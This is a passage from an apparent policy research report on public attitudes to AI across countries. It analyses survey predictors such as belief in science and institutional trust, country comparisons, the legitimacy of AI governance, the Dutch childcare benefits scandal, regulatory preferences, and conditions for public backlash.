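Flanders and Nungsari examined which of people's other survey answers best predict whether they think AI is good or bad for humanity. The data cover 40,960 people in 24 countries, where interviews began in 2024 or 2025. They trained a computer model on some respondents and used it to predict the opinions of others. The model used 287 pieces of information about each person, on subjects such as religion, politics, family life, schooling and trust, but not the person's country.

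The model consists of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. One tree might first divide people by their view of science and then divide the science enthusiasts by age. The model can therefore pick up a characteristic that matters only for some people, which an ordinary regression misses unless the researchers look for it.

The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that, given one randomly chosen person who thinks AI is good and one who thinks it is bad, the model rates the first as more likely to be favourable. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

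| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| All 287 pieces of information | 0.769 |
| The same, without the question on whether science makes the world better | 0.747 |
| A separate model for each country (average) | 0.731 |
| Trained on 23 countries, tested on the 24th (average) | 0.654 |

Even with all this information, the model gets almost one pair in four wrong, so people's opinions of AI evidently don't follow very closely from their other beliefs. The researchers sorted respondents into eleven groups, and differences between the groups accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in opinions of AI.

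### Belief in science

People's views on whether science and technology make the world better or worse improved the model's predictions the most, and were also the most dependable predictor. Flanders and Nungsari ran a separate model ten times for each country, dividing the respondents at random each time, and listed the ten strongest predictors from each run. The science question appeared on at least five of the ten lists in 20 of the 24 countries. Gender, the next most frequent predictor, did so in only five countries.

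Dropping the science question lowers the AUC by 0.022, so the model gets about two more pairs wrong out of every 100. The drop is small for the strongest predictor because the other answers make up for much of the loss. For example, a person who believes in science is also more likely to have a degree, and the model still uses that answer. The fall in AUC therefore measures only what the science question adds to the other answers, which is less than its whole connection with opinions of AI.

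A second analysis gives a better idea of the size of the link. It compares people in the same country who are alike on ten broad measures, including their view of institutions, and differ only in their belief in science. Flanders and Nungsari sorted countries into three groups by people's values, without looking at opinions of AI, and ran the analysis for each group.

| Group of countries | Favourable to AI, among people with an opinion | Difference when belief in science is one standard deviation higher |
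|---|---|---|
| Religious and traditional: Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 65.7% | No clear difference |
| Mixed: ten countries, including Kenya, Malaysia and Peru | 57.3% | 8 points more favourable |
| Secular and liberal: ten countries, including Greece, Singapore and the United States | 61.0% | 14 points more favourable |

AI is itself a technology, so people who dislike AI may give a gloomier answer about technology in general. That would make the link between the two views partly circular, like the one between enthusiasm for AI and trust in one's country to regulate it. Flanders and Nungsari reply that the two judgements are distinct, because AI raises particular worries about surveillance, jobs and machines making decisions. Rice and Wu's earlier results also help to answer the objection, because they found a similar link in data from before ChatGPT, when few people can have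 based their view of science on what they thought of AI.

Belief in science explains differences between people much better than differences between countries. Within most countries, people who believe more strongly in science are more favourable to AI. But the four religious and traditional countries are the most favourable to AI, even though belief in science is low there.

The traditional countries' lead may be overstated, however, because the percentages leave out people who had never heard of AI. Among those who either gave an opinion or said they hadn't heard of AI, people who hadn't heard of it make up about 17% in the traditional countries, 13% in the mixed group and 6% in the secular group. If we count them as not favourable, the favourable shares become about 54%, 50% and 57%, which puts the secular countries ahead. This correction is approximate because the Moroccan and Singaporean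 data record nobody as not having heard of AI. Still, the high rating in the traditional countries comes from a more select part of the population.

The models also predict poorly in countries they weren't trained on. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, a model trained on the other countries did little better than chance, with an AUC below 0.55 in each. The average across all 24 countries was 0.654, and the lowest score, 0.482, was worse than chance. The average should be compared with 0.760 rather than 0.769, because these models could not use information on how people's answers compared with those of others in their own country. People in Indonesia and Canada, for example, seem to favour AI for different reasons.

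### Trust in the same analysis

Trust predicted attitudes to AI less well than belief in science did. Flanders and Nungsari combined 43 questions into a measure of institutional legitimacy, which is high for people who find their institutions competent and honest and see little corruption or electoral cheating. People who scored higher were more favourable to AI in the mixed and the secular countries, even after adjustment for belief in science and the other measures. In the four traditional countries there was no reliable link. The differences between the three groups could easily be due to chance, so they are weak evidence that trust matters only in some places.

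For some questions about government, the relationship was even reversed. After accounting for everything else, the first model could predict a less favourable view of AI for people with more confidence in the government than is usual in their country. If two Canadians give the same answers on science, corruption, business and the courts, but one has more confidence in the government, the model might predict that this person likes AI slightly less. People with more confidence aren't necessarily less favourable overall, because their other answers may already have captured the favourable part of their trust. But the result suggests that confidence in the government of the day adds little of its own.

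The ranking of predictors puts trust at a slight disadvantage, because the model divides the credit for trust among dozens of questions with similar answers, while belief in science is a single question that gets the credit for everything it predicts. The researchers tested how much accuracy falls without the science questions, but they don't report the same test with all the questions on institutions removed. Rice and Wu used one score for trust and one for belief in science, and found the two about equally important. So the evidence that belief in science matters is stronger than the evidence that it matters more than trust.

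The conflict between individual-level and country-level associations also appears, on a smaller scale, among the eleven groups of people. Secular individualists, who have rather weak confidence in institutions, are the most favourable group, at 62.2%. The group that Flanders and Nungsari call "institution-trusting civic joiners" is at 56.4%, slightly below the average for all respondents. Yet among the secular individualists, those who thought better of institutions were more favourable to AI. People with more trust can therefore be more favourable than others in their group without high trust making the group as a whole favourable.

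Trust in AI tends to be higher in countries where people trust each other less. But among the individuals in this study, those who thought others trustworthy tended to be more favourable to AI, the opposite of what substitution predicts. Low interpersonal trust is therefore unlikely to explain why some countries accept AI more than others.

These results are correlations, so a factor that predicts opinions well does not necessarily cause them. The data are a provisional release, and the 24 countries are not a representative sample of the world. The researchers describe their work as exploratory, meaning that they chose the groups and measures as they went along, which makes it easier to mistake chance patterns for real ones. To check their findings, they formed the eleven groups in three other ways. The only finding that held up every time was that the link with belief in science is stronger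 in some groups than in others.

### Twelve countries compared

Comparing countries requires answers to an AI question from a single survey, along with data on the rival explanations. The table below combines results for the twelve OECD members that took part in both Pew's 2025 survey on AI and the OECD's 2023 survey on trust. The 2023 trust survey is more suitable than the 2025 one because it came before Pew's interviews, and a cause should come before its effect.

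The Gini coefficients come from the OECD's Income Distribution Database and are for income after taxes and benefits in about 2020. Public social spending comes from the OECD's Social Expenditure Database and is for 2019, the last year before the pandemic inflated spending. Income is gross domestic product (GDP) per person in 2024, in US dollars, from the World Bank. The figures in these last three columns are approximate, so small differences between countries mean little.

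| Country | Mainly concerned about AI, 2025, from Poushter and colleagues | Trust the national government, 2023 | Gini coefficient, about 2020 | Social spending, share of GDP, 2019 | GDP per person, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 50% | 36% | 0.33 | 28% | $40,000 |
| Australia | 49% | 46% | 0.32 | 21% | $64,000 |
| Greece | 47% | 32% | 0.31 | 25% | $25,000 |
| Canada | 45% | 49% | 0.29 | 19% | $54,000 |
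| United Kingdom | 39% | 27% | 0.35 | 20% | $53,000 |
| Spain | 39% | 37% | 0.33 | 25% | $35,000 |
| France | 35% | 34% | 0.29 | 31% | $46,000 |
| Mexico | 35% | 54% | 0.42 | 7% | $14,000 |
| Netherlands | 34% | 44% | 0.30 | 16% | $68,000 |
| Sweden | 31% | 43% | 0.28 | 25% | $57,000 |
| Germany | 29% | 36% | 0.30 | 26% | $56,000 |
| South Korea | 16% | 37% | 0.33 | 12% | $36,000 |

A rank correlation measures whether countries that rank high on one list tend to rank high on another. It uses only their order, so one extreme value can't dominate the result. If trust makes people less concerned about AI, the most trusting countries should be the least concerned, and the correlation between trust and concern should be clearly negative.

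For this report, we ranked the 12 countries from 1 (highest) to 12 (lowest) on concern and on trust, giving countries with the same figure the average of their places. For each country, we then subtracted one rank from the other and squared the difference.

| Country | Rank on concern | Rank on trust | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1 | 8.5 | −7.5 | 56.25 |
| Australia | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
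| Greece | 3 | 11 | −8 | 64 |
| Canada | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 5.5 | 12 | −6.5 | 42.25 |
| Spain | 5.5 | 6.5 | −1 | 1 |
| France | 7.5 | 10 | −2.5 | 6.25 |
| Mexico | 7.5 | 1 | 6.5 | 42.25 |
| Netherlands | 9 | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| Sweden | 10 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Germany | 11 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| South Korea | 12 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 30.25 |

The squares add up to 303.5. The last step puts this sum into the formula for the rank correlation, where n is the number of countries:

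rank correlation = 1 − (6 × sum of squares) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 303.5) ÷ (12 × 143) = −0.06

(With tied countries the formula is slightly inexact, but here the error is only about 0.01.)

Trust in government therefore barely predicts which of these 12 countries are concerned about AI. Italy, Greece and Britain fit the trust explanation, with low trust and fairly high concern. But Australia and Canada have high concern despite high trust, which offsets the pattern in the other three.

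Leaving out one country changes the result. Without Greece, the correlation becomes +0.08, so the more trusting countries are very slightly more concerned. Without Australia, it is −0.24, which looks like modest support for the trust explanation.

The correlation depends as much on the year of the trust data as on the choice of countries. In South Korea, 37% of people trusted the national government in 2023 and 51% did in late 2025. Between the two surveys, parliament impeached the president for declaring martial law, and voters elected a new one. Using the later figure for South Korea and keeping the other eleven countries' figures unchanged moves the correlation from −0.06 to −0.25. But Pew surveyed South Koreans between January and April 2025, during the crisis, so trust in a government that took office that June can hardly explain their calm about AI.

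The other three explanations do no better:

| Characteristic | Correlation with concern that the explanation predicts | Actual rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the national government | Negative | −0.06 |
| Inequality (Gini coefficient) | Positive | 0.22 |
| Social spending | Negative | 0.25 |
| Income per person | Positive | −0.14 |

With 12 countries, a rank correlation must be above about 0.59 or below about -0.59 to be statistically significant, and none of these comes close. The correlations for social spending and income run opposite to the predicted direction, since countries that spend more are slightly more concerned and richer countries are slightly less concerned. Inequality does best, and its correlation rises to about 0.4 without South Korea, which is fairly unequal but has very little concern about AI. That still isn't significant, and choosing which country to drop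 after seeing the results can improve almost any correlation.

These results are too imprecise to refute any of the explanations. The true correlation between trust and concern could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, which is consistent with trust strongly reducing concern or with trust increasing it. Twelve countries are also too few to show the effect of trust after adjusting for income, inequality and social spending together, because the equation would have to estimate five numbers from 12 cases.

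### Singapore, Norway, Greece and South Korea

When there are too few countries for statistics, individual cases can still be useful if the explanations predict different things for them. Singapore, Norway, Greece and South Korea have unusual combinations of trust, wealth and attitudes to AI. The table gives a rough judgement of whether each explanation would have predicted each country's attitude.

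| Explanation of acceptance | Singapore: enthusiastic | Norway: doubtful about government AI | Greece: concerned | South Korea: little concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in institutions | Fits | Doesn't fit | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| Substitution for distrusted officials | Doesn't fit | Fits | Doesn't fit | Unclear |
| Weaker democracy | Fits | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| Lower income | Doesn't fit | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
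| Strong welfare state | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Unclear | Doesn't fit |

Singapore is the best case for the trust explanation. Its people are enthusiastic about AI even though the country is rich, which counts against the income explanation, and even though it spends much less on welfare than most rich countries, which counts against the welfare explanation. But Singapore is also less democratic than most rich countries, so its people's enthusiasm fits the democracy explanation just as well as the trust one.

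Norway offers a test of the democracy and trust explanations, because it is as democratic as any country and most Norwegians trust their government. The OECD found doubts about government AI there, which fit the democracy explanation and count against the trust explanation. But the doubts also fit the substitution explanation, since people who are satisfied with their officials have little reason to want machines instead. Norway's generous benefits don't seem to have eased these doubts, though the OECD's question wasn't about jobs.

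However, the evidence from Norway favors a different explanation when the question changes. Norwegians were comparatively accepting of AI in the Melbourne/KPMG survey, which fits the trust explanation's prediction that a trusting country accepts AI and counts against the democracy explanation. If Norwegians accept AI but not officials' use of it, trust in a government doesn't automatically extend to the government's software, even though trust transfer is supposed to explain that extension.

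Greeks have little trust in their officials, so the substitution explanation predicts that they would welcome software that replaces those officials. The income explanation also predicts that Greeks would accept AI, because Greece is the poorest of the four countries. Yet Greeks are worried about AI, which is evidence against both explanations.

Trust in the European Union is also relevant to the Greek case. According to Poushter and colleagues, of the nine EU publics surveyed, Germans and Dutch people are the most likely to trust the EU to regulate AI, while the French, Greeks, Italians and Poles are the least likely. Concern about AI averages 32% in the first two countries and 42% in the other four. The same EU law on AI applies in all six, so the law itself can't explain the differences in trust. They probably reflect what people think of the EU in general, since Pew found that people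 with a more positive view of the EU are more likely to trust it on AI. The higher concern in the countries with less trust supports the trust explanation, but six countries are weak evidence.

Almost none of the explanations fit South Korea. It is rich and democratic, its people have only average trust in its ability to regulate AI, it spends little on welfare, and its incomes are no more equal than Italy's. Some factor outside the five explanations must matter there, perhaps the country's long success in electronics. Belief in science is an obvious candidate, but Flanders and Nungsari had no data from South Korea or Norway.

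The democracy explanation fits three of the four countries in the table, more than any other. That doesn't establish it as the best explanation, because the four countries are hand-picked and the Norwegian result depends on which survey we believe. The trust explanation fits two countries, but the result for one of them, Singapore, would be the same if democracy were the real reason.

### A better test

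All of these comparisons use data from one point in time, so they can't separate trust from everything else that makes Norway different from Greece. Repeated surveys in the same countries could isolate the effect of trust much better. If Greeks came to trust their government more, Greece would still have the same history, religion and climate, and nearly the same income and age structure. Researchers could then check whether Greeks also became more accepting of AI.

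The two-level equation compares levels of trust, but this test compares changes:

change in acceptance = a + b × change in trust + error

Anything about a country that stays the same drops out of the equation, because it adds nothing to a change. The term a is the change in acceptance shared by all countries, for example because of a new AI model or a worldwide scandal, and b is the extra change in acceptance for each percentage point that trust rises. Suppose trust rises by 20 percentage points in one country and acceptance rises by 5, while in similar countries trust stays flat and acceptance rises by 3. The shared change is then 3 points, and the remaining 2 are attributed to trust, so b is 0.1 (2 ÷ 20).

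Testing the trust explanation in Australia requires comparison countries. The share of Australians who trust their government rose from 46% in 2023 to a majority in late 2025. The share who are mainly concerned about AI also rose, from 49% in Pew's 2025 survey to 53% in its 2026 survey. These increases don't necessarily contradict the trust explanation, because Lippert reports growing concern in other countries too, and Australians might have become even more concerned if trust had not risen.

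The main difficulty is that the effect is probably small. Rice and Wu's results imply that b is about 0.1. Even Iceland's exceptional rise in trust, from 36% to 59%, would then raise acceptance by only 2.3 points (0.1 × 23). The margin of error on a change between two polls of 1,000 people each is about 4.4 points, so they would probably miss a rise this small. Reducing that margin to 2.3 points would take about 3,600 people in each poll.

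Combining data from many countries helps, but slowly. Suppose a survey covers 30 countries, trust typically moves by 8 points between two rounds, and acceptance moves by 4.6 points for reasons unrelated to trust, including sampling error. The standard error of b, its typical margin of uncertainty, is then about 0.1 (4.6 ÷ (8 × √30)), as large as the effect itself. Data from five such intervals would reduce it to just under 0.05, barely small enough to detect an effect of 0.1. With a survey every two years, that would take a decade. If good institutions also reassure people who distrust them, the effect would be larger and could be detected sooner.

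Elections offer a quicker test, because supporters of the governing party tend to have more trust in their country to regulate AI. In March 2025, under a Republican president, Poushter and colleagues found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to do so. When another party takes power, trust should rise among its supporters and fall among the losing party's within months, while both groups see the same news about AI. If trust makes people accept AI, the winning party's supporters should become more accepting than the losing party's.

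This test works only if the parties don't also disagree about AI. A voter whose party leader promises to restrict AI may become warier of it after an election because of that promise, whatever happens to the voter's trust in institutions. The test would be most reliable in countries where AI is not yet a party issue, though there may soon be few of them.

Interviewing the same people each time would be better still, because researchers could then see whether trust or acceptance changes first. If trust comes first, people whose trust rose between the first and second interviews should become more accepting of AI by the third. If acceptance comes first, as Poortinga and Pidgeon's results on genetically modified food suggest, people who became more accepting of AI should come to trust its regulators later.

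The surveys should measure general trust and belief in science with separate questions that don't mention AI. They should ask at least two questions about acceptance, one about AI in society and one about the government's use of it, because Norwegians seem to answer these so differently. Pollsters would also have to keep the wording and the way they find respondents the same in every round, since switching from home interviews to an online panel could by itself change the results more than trust is ever likely to.

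## What the evidence means for the legitimacy of AI governance

Institutional trust seems to explain little of why countries differ in their acceptance of AI, but governments have other reasons to want trust. They need people to follow rules on AI, use public services that rely on it and put up with some decisions they dislike. People are more likely to do these things if they think the government has the right to decide. This is a question of legitimacy, which means whether a rule or authority is rightful.

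### Acceptance, trust and legitimacy

People can accept AI even if they had no part in making the rules that govern it. For example, a student in Nairobi may like a chatbot whose safety rules come from California and Brussels, where she can't vote.

The public can also distrust AI but regard its regulator as legitimate. For example, a man may think driverless cars are dangerous and expect the transport agency to miss faults in them. He may still agree that the agency should decide whether to license them, because an elected parliament gave it that job and a court can overrule it.

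British polls from 2023 suggest that many people want the government to do more to regulate AI but doubt that it can do so effectively. In one poll, 68% of adults had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and in another, 60% thought it was doing too little to regulate AI (both cited in Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*). Unless opinion changed a lot between the two polls, at least 28% of people held both views (68 + 60 − 100).

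Legitimacy has two senses. In the descriptive sense, an authority is legitimate if the people under it believe it is rightful. The sociologist Max Weber used this sense in *Economy and Society* (1922), which sorts systems of rule by people's reasons for believing they are rightful, such as tradition, devotion to a leader or respect for law. In the moral sense, an authority is legitimate if it meets a standard that justifies its power, whatever people believe. The philosopher John Rawls proposed such a standard in *Political Liberalism* (1993). It is roughly that a government uses its power properly when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably accept.

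An authority can have descriptive legitimacy without normative legitimacy, or the reverse. Suppose a state censors all news of faulty AI, and 90% of its people think its AI regulator is rightful. The regulator is legitimate in Weber's descriptive sense but probably not in Rawls's normative sense. A false rumour could leave a careful regulator in a fair democracy with normative legitimacy but little descriptive legitimacy. Surveys measure only what people believe, so high reported trust in China or Vietnam is at most evidence of descriptive legitimacy.

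Descriptive legitimacy still has practical value. The psychologist Tom Tyler, who interviewed Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), found that people's belief in the authorities' legitimacy influenced whether they obeyed the law more than fear of punishment did. An AI regulator can't inspect every company, so it depends on many of them complying without inspection.

### Should governments try to raise trust?

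The argument for raising trust is that public resistance can block the benefits of AI in public services. The OECD identified such resistance as a potential challenge in almost half of the government uses of AI it reviewed. If trusting people are more accepting of AI, governments can reduce this resistance by raising trust. *Artificial intelligence technology, public trust, and effective governance* (2025) goes further and treats public trust as necessary for governing new technology effectively.

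Better services might also increase trust. The OECD estimates that satisfaction with administrative services is associated with a 5.4 percentage point higher level of trust in the civil service. If AI improved those services, trust and acceptance could reinforce each other.

But a government would probably gain less acceptance than this argument suggests. Rice and Wu's results imply that a 10-point rise in the share of trusting people would raise acceptance by only about 1 point. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports that the strongest predictors of trust in AI in the Melbourne/KPMG survey were confidence in its developers and in the adequacy of its regulation. Both predictors already concern AI, so they don't show that general trust would have the same effect.

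A more basic objection is that trust is worth having only where institutions deserve it. In the earlier example of the council that uses software to sort housing claims, a claimant is better off accepting the software only if the chance of a wrongful refusal is below 1 in 20.

Suppose the true chance is 1 in 10, and one claimant rightly refuses the software. The council could persuade her through advertising that the chance is 1 in 50, or it could improve its checks until that is true. She would accept the software in either case, but she would benefit only if the checks had improved, and would be worse off if she had accepted because of the advertising. A poll that measured only trust or acceptance would show the same improvement in both cases.

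The political scientists Madalina Busuioc and Martino Maggetti make this kind of objection in their 2026 article *Worthy of Trust?*. As Flanders and Nungsari summarise it, the article argues for calibrating trust rather than simply maximising it, and calibrated trust rests on vulnerability, accountability and demonstrated trustworthiness. In practice, this means people should ask for more proof when they have more to lose, someone should have to answer for mistakes, and confidence should follow evidence that a system works.

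In *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, an earlier conference paper, Busuioc and Maggetti warn of "manufactured trust", which governments create when they try to increase confidence in AI decisions regardless of how well the systems perform. They accept that unconditional distrust can make government less effective, but argue that some "healthy skepticism" helps keep AI fair and accountable.

Calibrated trust is difficult because most people can't check an AI system themselves. They need auditors, courts and journalists to do it for them, and then have to decide whether to trust these checkers. *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance* (Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik, 2024) uses the term "watchful trust" for a similar mixture of reliance and vigilance. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) points out that trust also varies between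 systems, people and contexts. People might have good reason to trust a tax office's software for answering questions but not its software for detecting fraud.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the OECD also wants clear accountability, continuous monitoring and ways for people to seek redress. A government that raises trust by improving its systems satisfies both sides, but they conflict when persuading the public is cheaper than fixing the software.

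### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands has long been one of Europe's more trusting countries, but its government wrongly accused about 26,000 families of benefit fraud. The case shows how misplaced confidence can let a harmful system continue for years.

Parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefits in advance, and the tax authority checks their claims later. In 2013, after news reports about organised benefit fraud, politicians demanded tougher action. The tax authority began using a model trained on past cases to give each application a risk score. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the scores depended partly on whether applicants were Dutch citizens, and officials who reviewed the high-scoring applications received no explanation of the scores.

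Officials and the law caused most of the harm, since the model only selected whom to check. The authority could demand back a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, such as a missing signature. Many parents owed tens of thousands of euros, and officials often refused them a repayment plan on the grounds that they had committed fraud. A more accurate model would have flagged fewer innocent people, but the rules would still have ruined families over minor errors.

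Several institutions could have stopped this. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017, but most victims waited years for help. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers. The government resigned the next month. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

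Much of the misplaced confidence was institutions' confidence in one another. Officials relied on the risk scores, judges on the tax authority's strict reading of the law, and politicians on assurances that the system caught fraudsters. The people who exposed the scandal doubted these assurances. They included a lawyer for the parents, a few journalists and two members of parliament. Their role supports Busuioc and Maggetti's case for scepticism.

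The Dutch scandal doesn't show that high public trust caused the failure. Britain is less trusting, yet its Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers on the evidence of faulty accounting software. The scandal also didn't leave the Dutch especially distrustful about AI. Four years after the government resigned, 68% still trusted their country to regulate AI. That trust may be a calibrated response to later reforms, or it may depend little on how the state has actually used algorithms.

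### What people want from regulation

Asking people which rules they prefer gives a government better guidance than asking whether they trust it. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, to measure how much each feature affects the choice.

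Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. The survey also asked how far people agreed that AI requires regulation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

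| Country | Average agreement that AI requires regulation | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Governments | International |
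| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |

Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. The 12-point figure includes the 43% of pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. When the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time and the innovation proposal about 40%. A government that put innovation first would therefore still have many supporters.

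Trust in government played a small role. It did not predict whether people thought AI requires regulation, though people who trusted government more had a stronger preference for governments over firms. Seeing AI as risky was a better predictor of support for regulation. So people who distrust their government may want AI regulated as much as those who trust it, but be less willing to let the government write the rules. A distrusted government therefore can't conclude that its people want AI unregulated.

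The views of well-off professionals could also weaken the legitimacy of AI governance. People with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs had an 8.5-point weaker preference for safety than people with none of these advantages, and an 8.6-point stronger preference for governments over firms. Officials who write AI rules mostly belong to the advantaged group, so they may underestimate how much the public wants safety.

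Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules that match public preferences are more likely to win trust and compliance. They think the European Union's approach comes closest to what people want, while the American approach, which emphasizes innovation and self-regulation, is furthest from it. Their argument is reasonable as a claim about descriptive legitimacy, but it doesn't settle whether the rules are morally legitimate, since a majority might prefer rules that are unfair to a minority.

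The experiment also leaves out trade-offs. "Safety" might be less popular if respondents were told it would delay a useful medical tool by two years. The respondents came from online panels, and 39% failed a strict attention check, though excluding them made little difference to the results.

People want safety, but they expect government AI to bring better and cheaper services more than fairness, openness or care with personal data. The OECD's 2024 *Risks that Matter* survey shows a similar pattern. In that survey, 40% thought using AI to process applications for social programmes was good for users, and 25% thought it was not. Only 32% trusted the government with data collected through digital tools and AI, while 37% did not. A government that advertises savings is therefore telling people what many already believe, without addressing their main doubts.

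Many people also feel they have no part in making the rules. Across OECD countries, 31% think the political system lets people like them have a say in what the government does, and 32% expect governments to adopt proposals from public consultations. In 2024, Belgium tried a more direct method by bringing together 60 randomly selected citizens to discuss AI in the European Union. Such a panel can produce informed advice, but it gives a say only to its members unless the government has to respond to its proposals.

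### Whose rules people trust abroad

Many countries will use AI that foreign companies build under foreign rules, so it matters whether their people trust other powers to regulate it. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* covers 25 countries in 2025, and The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports newer figures for seven middle-income countries.

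| Regulator | 25 countries, 2025: median trust | 25 countries, 2025: median distrust | Seven middle-income countries, 2026: median trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 35% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 43% |

The two surveys covered different countries, so the change in order doesn't show that China overtook the others in a year. The 2026 group includes Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, none of which was in the 2025 survey. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reports that the comparison covered 12 countries and regions, although Pew surveyed 37 countries that year.

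Trust in foreign regulators seems to reflect people's general opinion of the foreign power more than their knowledge of its AI laws. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In Poland, the equivalent figures for the EU were 61% and 17%. A war or a trade dispute could change such trust quickly, even if the rules on AI stayed the same. Pew's Moira Fagan noted that views of China had improved in many middle-income countries over the previous year. But *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership* (Ruberry, 2026) reported a decline for both countries in another survey.

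No single power could write AI rules for the world and expect most people to see them as legitimate. The EU was the most trusted power on AI in 2025. Majorities trusted it in Nigeria, Australia, Indonesia, Kenya and Canada, but only about a third or fewer did in Mexico, Argentina and Brazil. Rules that countries write together and enforce at home would probably have wider support, since the median share of people who trusted their own country on AI was 55%.

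However, national enforcement would not suit every country. About 40% of Greeks trust the EU to regulate AI, nearly twice the share who trust Greece to do it. Where people think their own institutions work badly, they may see an outside regulator as more legitimate than a national one.

An agreement between the United States and China would face the greatest distrust. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, surveyed both countries and found that people trusted their own government most and the rival least. In Pew's survey, only 13% of Americans trusted China to regulate AI, so most would see little value in a treaty that relied on China's promises. Inspections by both sides or by a neutral body would reduce the treaty's reliance on trust in the rival.

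Li also found that people who think AI benefits society and who support international cooperation have more trust in many governments and organisations, including the rival. Li suggests that stressing shared benefits could narrow the gap. But people who support cooperation may be more trusting in general, in which case such messages would change few minds.

### What governments could justify

What a government can reasonably do with AI, and what it first has to show, depends on whether people trust that government and how they feel about AI.

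Norwegians and Icelanders mostly trust their governments but are sceptical of government AI. Danes also trust their institutions, yet in the Melbourne/KPMG survey they trusted AI slightly less than Romanians did (3.8 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale). All three governments could justify binding rules on companies and small trials in public services, particularly where officials can easily correct mistakes. Health and education may be good places to start, because people in both Denmark and Romania have more trust in hospitals and schools that use AI than in technology companies or government regulators.

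Governments could not treat votes or general trust as consent to every use of AI. For each system, they would have to show how often it makes mistakes, whether some groups suffer more of them, and how people can get a human to review a decision. The Dutch case is a reason to give that evidence to outside auditors even when the public isn't demanding it.

Nigerians are among the most optimistic people about AI but tend to have little trust in their political institutions. Their government could justify helping people get useful AI products and protecting them from fraud and unsafe products. But enthusiasm for chatbots would not justify police surveillance, because people who like a product haven't agreed to let the state use AI against them.

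The government would mainly have to show that it can enforce its rules. *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries* (2026), an interview study in Nigeria, argues that new laws will be credible only if well-resourced institutions can hold AI companies to account. One participant thought trust was impossible while judges and policymakers lacked a basic understanding of AI. If people welcome software because they distrust officials, the government would also have to show that those officials can't secretly change the software's decisions.

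Public confidence alone would not show that the rules work. Romanians rated the safeguards around AI as more adequate than Danes did (4.2 against 3.7), although the same EU AI law covers both countries. Leaving regulation to companies could also be popular, and Brazilians slightly prefer it, but voters can't remove a company's managers if they regulate badly.

Greece and the United States combine low trust with concern about AI. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a Pew survey in which 67% of Americans distrusted the government to regulate AI, 59% distrusted companies, and 40% expected AI to make society worse. The US government could still justify protective rules, because Americans want regulation despite their distrust. Using AI to decide who gets benefits or whom the police investigate would be much harder to justify.

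Promises to use AI responsibly are unlikely to persuade people who think the government breaks its promises. To persuade them, the government would have to show that it has limited its own power, for example by letting people challenge decisions in court and by giving an independent body access to its systems. Simple rules also help because more people can check whether they are obeyed. A ban on facial recognition cameras in schools, for example, is easier for the public to check than a requirement to use them "appropriately".

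## Which countries may see a backlash

A backlash against AI means organised or electoral resistance, such as a protest, a strike or a vote to block a data centre. Resistance takes more time, money and help from others than telling a pollster that AI is worrying, so widespread concern doesn't by itself show that a country is close to a backlash.

### What turns concern into resistance

Resistance usually needs four things besides concern:

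- a visible cost, such as a higher electricity bill
- someone to blame for it
- organisers, such as a union or a residents' group
- a channel, such as a ballot, a court, a strike or a street protest

A planned data centre is easier to oppose than job losses from AI, because it has a known location and owner and usually needs permission from a local council that residents can vote out. Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but a graduate who can't find work can't easily tell whether AI is the reason or which company is responsible, and no local vote would get her a job.

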